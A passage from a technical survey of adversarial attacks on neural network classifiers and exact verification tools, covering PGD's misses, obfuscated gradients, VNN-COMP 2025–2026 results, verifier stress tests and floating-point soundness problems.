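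The settings also matter. On CIFAR-10, Brendel and Bethge's attack exceeded the optimal distance by 51% with the faster settings and by 509% with the stronger ones, probably because the stronger settings used such a small step size that the attack stopped too early. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months choosing the stronger settings by hand, using images that were not in the comparison. Running the same seven attacks with default settings may give less accurate distances.

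Marro and Lombardi published every adversarial example from the experiment, both exact and heuristic, as a dataset called UG100. The developer of a new attack can run it on the same networks and images and compare the results with the known optima without rerunning the solver. The reference distances in *AttackBench* are purely heuristic. If their error is similar to that of Marro and Lombardi's pool, they are a few percent too large on average, but this estimate may not carry over because the two benchmarks cover very different networks.

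### Attacks missed at a fixed budget

Many evaluations report the share of images that can be attacked within a fixed budget, and a heuristic can be less accurate on this measure. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with their exact solver on the full MNIST test set. They used four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each trained against a convex relaxation for a different $L_\infty$ budget. The solver finished on every image, so the errors in the fourth column are exact. The last column is calculated from the other three and gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

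| Budget | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At a budget of 0.4, PGD suggests that the network withstands attack on 60.8% of images, when the true figure is 51.0%.

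Tjeng and colleagues attribute PGD's misses to its starting point. PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of some adversarial example, meaning the set of points from which descent leads to that example. These basins usually cover much of the ball when the nearest adversarial example is close to the original image, but may cover little of it when that example is barely within the budget. When they grouped the vulnerable images by minimal perturbation, PGD's success rate with one random start was high for small perturbations and fell sharply as the perturbation approached the budget. At the same minimal perturbation, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets.

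This helps reconcile the table with the small average gaps in distance. With a budget of 0.4, an attack that overshoots the optimum by 5% fails only on images whose minimal perturbation is between about 0.38 and 0.4. The number of such images depends on the network. If training pushes many minimal perturbations to just inside the budget, a small error in distance becomes a large error in robust accuracy. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible near the edge of the ball, so that it appears robust under PGD but is not.

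More restarts would probably have reduced the number of misses, but restarts do not eliminate them. In an example from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), PGD attacked a small convolutional network with a perturbation budget of 0.1, running for 200 steps from each of ten random starts. The worst perturbation it found for an image of an 8 did not change the label, although a successful attack existed.

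PGD can rank networks' robustness in the wrong order. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) compared networks trained against perturbations of different sizes, testing them all at the smallest size. The networks trained against larger perturbations had higher accuracy according to the exact solver but lower accuracy under PGD. Binarized networks replace ReLUs with step functions, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack has to use an approximate gradient. The reversal may therefore be less likely for ReLU networks.

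### Small networks and unfinished problems

All three comparisons of distance used very small networks. Croce and Hein's networks had at most 65 hidden units. Marro and Lombardi's had between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and none of their CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unmodified images correctly. Solvers still limit the size of the networks such studies can cover, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the practical limit of mixed-integer and semidefinite formulations at a few thousand ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with far more ReLUs, but nearly all of those ReLUs were stable.

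The "true optimum" is the optimum of the network as the solver models it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a deployed network can behave differently from that model because of rounding.

Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which the solver had not proved its answer optimal, an average of 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR-10. On one CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the solver finished on only 56.3% of images. If it tends to fail on the same images as the heuristics, the published average gaps between the heuristic and optimal results are too low.

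There is some reason to suspect this. On the ordinary network of Carlini and colleagues, the average attack distance in the $L_\infty$ norm was 0.042 for the problems Reluplex solved and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver had mostly finished the problems with close adversarial examples. PGD also does best on those. When Carlini and colleagues average over all 90 problems, using the best distance known when the solver stopped, the solver's improvement over the attack falls from 11.6% to 6.0%. But the lower figure does not show that the attack did better on the unsolved problems, because the solver had not finished searching them for closer examples.

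Marro and Lombardi's detailed results are more reassuring about the exclusion of unfinished problems. For one CIFAR-10 architecture, the solver finished every image under all three kinds of training, so nothing was excluded. The average excess was 2.11%, 3.10% and 2.35%, close to the overall average of 2.21%. The solver finished 97% of the images for the MNIST network with the largest excess, 8.76%, and the CIFAR-10 network with the most exclusions had an excess of only 1.44%. Exclusions may still hide larger errors within a network, but the networks with more exclusions do not look more accurate as a group.

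### Judging a defence

Carlini and colleagues used their exact distances to test whether adversarial training works or only defeats the attacks used to measure it. Reluplex solved 35 of the 90 $L_\infty$ problems on both networks. On these, adversarial training raised the average minimal perturbation from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. They also call this a 423% improvement, but a factor of 4.2 is an increase of about 320%. They describe the result as the first proof that a defence designed without any guarantee had increased robustness.

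The proof covers only these 35 problems, not the network in general. On seven of them, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. The 35 are also not typical, because they include only problems that Reluplex could solve on the ordinary network. Over all 90 problems, the smallest known distances average 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3, but many of these distances are only upper bounds.

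In this case, the heuristic attack would have led to the same conclusion. On the same 35 problems, Carlini and Wagner's distances rose by a factor of 4.3, from 0.042 on the original network to 0.18 on the defended one, and the attack was about as far from the optimum on both. An attack can compare two networks fairly if its error is the same on each, but confirming that here required the exact distances.

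Some defences increase the attack's error instead of moving the adversarial examples. Suppose a defender adds one ReLU to the worked network and caps its margin at 0.1:

$$g(x) - \max(g(x) - 0.1,\, 0) = \min(g(x),\, 0.1).$$

Every label stays the same, and the nearest attack is still at $-1.4$. But the margin is now flat from $-1.3$ to $1.9$, so the gradient is zero there and PGD cannot move. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, a random start succeeds only if it falls to the left of $-1.3$, which has probability 1/15. Ten random starts therefore all fail about half the time, compared with 1.7% before. An exact solver must handle one more ReLU but returns the same answer.

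An attacker who knows about the cap can remove it and follow $g$ directly. Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation in a similar way. Distillation pushes the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients almost vanish, so the attack uses the logits instead. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues named this kind of effect "obfuscated gradients".

None of the training methods in Marro and Lombardi's study was designed to hide gradients, and they say that their results may not hold for other defended models. The average excess of 2% or 4% therefore does not show how well the same attacks would do against a defence that hides gradients. Gradient attacks can also fail badly on a network that was not designed to mislead them. For example, PGD failed badly, even with 10,000 restarts, on the adversarially trained MNIST network that Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked with their region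 search.

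## Tests of the exact solvers themselves

The comparisons in the previous section assume that the exact solver's answer is correct. If a solver finds an attack, it is easy to check by running the network on it. If a solver finds that no attack exists, there is usually no input to test, so a bug or rounding error can go unnoticed. Researchers look for such errors by giving the same problems to several solvers and by building networks for which they already know the correct answer.

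### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The latest edition, in 2026, had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

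Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property is usually that every image within a given distance of the original gets the same label. The tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. The time limits in a set of problems can total at most six hours, enough for 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

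A correct answer of either kind scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout scores zero, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. On a set of sentence-classification problems, NeuralSAT, one of the stronger tools, gave 963 correct answers but received 86 penalties and scored −3,270 points.

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If one tool reports that no attack exists and another reports an attack, the second must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. A valid attack proves the first tool wrong. If no tool finds one, the answer "no attack exists" counts as correct, even if the tool's computation doesn't justify it.

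One entrant, SobolBox, gives such answers without a proof. It samples inputs, searches from the most promising ones, and may report that no attack exists if it finds none. Its developer describes these reports as unsound. SobolBox still got credit for 204 of them in 2026 and received only two penalties. On one set of 21 image-generation problems, it got credit for nine, one more than any other tool.

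The organisers also set rules for when a reported attack is valid. Earlier editions accepted inputs that violated the constraints within a small tolerance, so a proof and an attack on the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the network's output misses the attack condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the attack does not count against tools that reported no attack. For example, in the worked network with a budget of 1.39995, the lowest margin is 0.00005, so a proof of robustness is correct, and a tool that reports $-1.39995$ as an attack earns points without overturning the proof.

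### Results in 2026

The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then bound propagation, without case splitting.

| Tool | Problems solved | Attacks found | Proofs that no attack exists | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
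| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which builds on β-CROWN, solved 93.8% of the problems. Almost a third of the problems came from the sentence-classification set, whose networks have only 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Its share of the rest was 90.9%.

SuperSimple found 85% as many attacks as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Case splitting therefore seems to matter much more for proofs than for attacks. However, SuperSimple had results on only 17 sets, and networks it could not process may explain part of the difference.

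Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty. Agate received 955, many because a late bug made it write invalid attacks, and the other seven received 180 in total. These counts include attacks with a missing or invalid input as well as wrong answers, so the number of false proofs is unknown.

Five tools received no penalties, including Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A clean record is some evidence that a tool is sound, but it covers only the problems where another tool found an attack.

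The largest network was VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems, in which the attacker could change between one and all 150,528 pixel values. These proofs are for fixed perturbation budgets, so they do not give the minimal perturbation. They are also weak evidence of how solving time grows with network size, because a small enough perturbation leaves most neurons stable even in a very large network.

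Some proofs are still hard, even for networks trained to be verifiable. A newer problem set uses six such networks, each with seven layers. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of them overall and on 14.3% for the worst network. The set contains 60 of these problems, including 18 of the timeouts, with an average limit of six minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, and no other tool solved more than 33.

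### How the choice of problems affects the results

The 93.8% can't be generalized to all attack problems, because the people who propose a set choose its networks, budgets and time limits, and they usually know what current tools can handle. For example, the object detector in the 2026 competition is a standard network whose main part was made much smaller. The participants vote on which sets enter the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators.

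Some choices make the problems harder instead. For two sets of image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the images that simple bound propagation could already verify. Another set uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable but the output stays the same. In the worked network, for example, the stable unit $h_1 = x + 3$ could become

$$3 + \max(x, 0) - \max(-x, 0),$$

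which has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this set, which includes the original networks as well as the rewritten ones. PyRAT solved 94.

### Networks with known answers

Two of the competition's problem sets test tools against answers that the designers built into the problems. The first set turns 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks with one hidden layer, much like the networks in the NP-hardness proofs. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved every problem. Three others found all 50 attacks but proved at most one of the remaining 50 networks safe.

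The second set, SoundnessBench, has 60 problems, some with hidden attacks that PGD is unlikely to find. SuperSimple found no attacks in this set, PyRAT found 7 and α,β-CROWN found 45. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on this set. The developers of α,β-CROWN had proposed the set, and their tool received its only main-track penalty on it.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents 225 problems in which no attack exists, so any reported attack is an error. One way to build such a problem is to compute a network's minimal perturbation with a mixed-integer solver and set the perturbation budget just below it. For the worked network, a budget of 99.9% of the minimal perturbation is 1.3986, and the lowest margin within that budget is 0.0014.

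Another construction uses a concave margin, whose lowest value over an $L_\infty$ ball always occurs at a corner. The correct class has a constant logit of 0, and the rival's logit is $h(x) - \beta$, where $h$ is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights. The margin is therefore $\beta - h(x)$. Setting $\beta$ to the largest value of $h$ at any corner, plus a constant $\gamma$, makes the lowest margin exactly $\gamma$. The logits depend on only some of the inputs, which limits the number of corners to check.

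The two-input network from the section on relaxations has this form, with

$$h(x) = \max(x_1 + x_2,\, 0) + \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0), \qquad \beta = 2.5.$$

In a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around zero, the largest value of $h$ at a corner is $2\varepsilon$, so the lowest margin is $2.5 - 2\varepsilon$. Without limits on the inputs, the minimal perturbation would be exactly 1.25. Both ReLUs receive zero input at the centre, so both are unstable in every ball, and the triangle relaxation is loose.

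A third construction uses pairs of ReLUs with inputs $\gamma + w \cdot (x - x_0)$ and $\gamma - w \cdot (x - x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the original input. The two inputs add up to $2\gamma$, so at least one is always $\gamma$ or more. The margin is the larger output of each pair, minimised over all pairs, so it never falls below $\gamma$. Interval arithmetic treats the two ReLUs separately and may allow both outputs to be zero.

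Troxell and colleagues ran five solvers with a ten-minute limit per problem. The table shows how many problems each solver answered correctly. A dash means the solver could not process the network.

| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the minimal perturbation | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Concave margin | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
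| Paired ReLUs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Convolutional layers that shrink perturbations | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | – | – |

The solvers ran on a CPU server, which put those that normally use a GPU at a disadvantage. Even so, the concave row shows that a general solver can time out on a problem with a simple solution. Running the network at each corner would settle all 22 problems, but the solvers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser.

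Several solvers reported nonexistent attacks when the budget was 99.9% of the minimal perturbation. Troxell and colleagues attribute most of these errors to numerical tolerances. The known answer is a less independent check here than in the other constructions, because it comes from an optimisation solver that also has tolerances.

They also tested budgets above the minimal perturbation, where an attack exists, and found a more serious error. One popular solver mishandled "or" conditions on the outputs, which untargeted attacks require, and reported that there was no attack. The developers have since fixed the bug.

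The same experiments help explain why some problems with few unstable neurons are slow, which Xiao and colleagues had left open. Troxell and colleagues measured how many input coordinates the margin depends on, using the ratio $\|\nabla m\|_1^2 / \|\nabla m\|_2^2$ averaged over sampled inputs. This ratio equals $r$ when the gradient is spread evenly over $r$ coordinates. When it was small, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on timeouts. In an older set of image networks, the ratio was above 1,000 for each of seven problems that at most two of the solvers could settle. This correlation does not establish the cause.

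### Why an exact proof can fail on a computer

Exact solvers model networks with real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format for networks, cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer rounds 16,777,216 + 1 to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0 instead of 1. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives the correct answer, so the result depends on the order of operations.

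Suppose someone adds a ReLU with input $g(x) + 16{,}777{,}216$ to the worked network, and the next layer subtracts the constant. The new ReLU is always active, so in real arithmetic the margin is still $g(x)$ and the minimal perturbation is still 1.4. In single precision, every margin from 0 to 1 becomes 0, which counts as an attack, so the nearest attack is now at about $-0.8$. A solver's proof of robustness for $\varepsilon = 1.2$ is therefore correct in real arithmetic but does not hold when the network runs in single precision.

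The solver's own arithmetic can also cause errors. Suppose a mixed-integer solver treats 0.00001 as 0, and its estimated upper limit on the input to $h_2$ is 100,000. The constraint $h_2 \le 100{,}000\,a$ then allows $h_2$ to reach 1 while the solver treats the neuron as inactive. Setting $h_2 = \tfrac13$ is enough to produce the false attack at $x = 0$. Running the network exposes that mistake, but rounding can also exclude a real attack, and then the solver returns a false proof.

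Two papers have deliberately exploited such errors. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found adversarial examples for an already trained network where an exact verifier had certified that none existed. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks whose adversarial examples such a verifier missed. A dishonest supplier could use the second method to get an unsafe network through an inspection. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extended the concern to the software and hardware that run a deployed network.

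### Tolerances, rounding and proof checking

One remedy is to prove that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error, not just zero. In single precision, adding $n$ numbers in any order gives an error of at most about $(n-1)\,2^{-24}$ times the sum of their absolute values. For the three numbers $g(x)$, 16,777,216 and $-16{,}777{,}216$, this bound is about 4. The lowest margin in the example is 0.2, so a solver that applied this rule would correctly refuse to certify the network. The rule may also reject some ordinary networks that are safe, because actual rounding errors are usually much smaller than the bound.

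Outward rounding accounts for the solver's own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the true one. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in floating point on a CPU, but they do not make this claim for its GPU mode, which it uses for large networks.

A check that takes less work is to run the network on sample inputs and confirm that every hidden value lies within the range the solver computed for it. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, includes such a check. A value outside its range reveals an error, but passing the check does not prove that the ranges hold for inputs outside the sample.

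The strongest protection against solver errors is a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the worked network with $\varepsilon = 1.2$, the proof has two cases. If $h_2$ is active, the margin is $5 + 5x + 4h_3$. Since $h_3 \ge -x - 0.9$ and $x \ge -1.2$, the margin is at least $1.4 + x \ge 0.2$. If $h_2$ is inactive, the margin is $2 - x + 4h_3$, which is at least 0.8 because $h_3 \ge 0$ and $x \le 1.2$. The checker only has to confirm, using exact fractions, that the two cases cover the whole ball and that the inequalities combine to give these bounds.

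Such a proof must cover every case the solver considered, and β-CROWN averaged more than 200,000 cases per problem on one CIFAR-10 network. A checked proof also applies only to the network in real arithmetic, unless the checker accounts for rounding in the deployed program. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition, so the 2026 competition relies on the tools' reported results wherever no attack contradicted them.

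### Networks that are not piecewise linear

A ReLU is linear in each of its two states, but a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, is not linear on any interval, so the attack cannot be split into a finite set of linear programs. Attention layers, which transformers use to weigh parts of the input against each other, raise the same difficulty because they multiply variables together and apply a softmax, which involves exponentials and division.

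Current tools extend branch and bound to such functions by splitting a function's input range and enclosing the function between straight lines on each piece. On a range of width $w$, the sigmoid is never more than about $0.012w^2$ from the line joining its endpoints. Halving the range therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter, but some error always remains. Enough splits can prove robustness when the lowest margin is positive, but the number needed grows without limit as that margin approaches zero.

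α,β-CROWN uses a method of this kind called GenBaB. PyRAT encloses softmax and sigmoid functions in a similar way and can split the input ranges. NNV, another competitor, also has a statistical method for large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

These methods work well on some networks. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 problems on electrical power grids, in which the networks include sigmoids, sines and cosines. Transformers are harder to verify, even when they are small. The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, compared with 138 million for VGG16, but α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 123 of the 200 images at a perturbation budget of one brightness level.

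ACT reported that all 200 images in the transformer set were robust, and it received full credit because no tool found an attack. The α,β-CROWN team, which built the set, had removed images with known attacks and warns that the set may not expose unsound solvers. ACT solved only 24.5% of the problems on the larger CIFAR-100 networks, so its perfect score on transformers needs an independent check.

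In Troxell and colleagues' stress test, all three solvers that could process softmax attention proved all 17 problems. These problems are easier than they may seem, because the construction makes the starting margin larger than a simple upper bound on how much the perturbation can change it.
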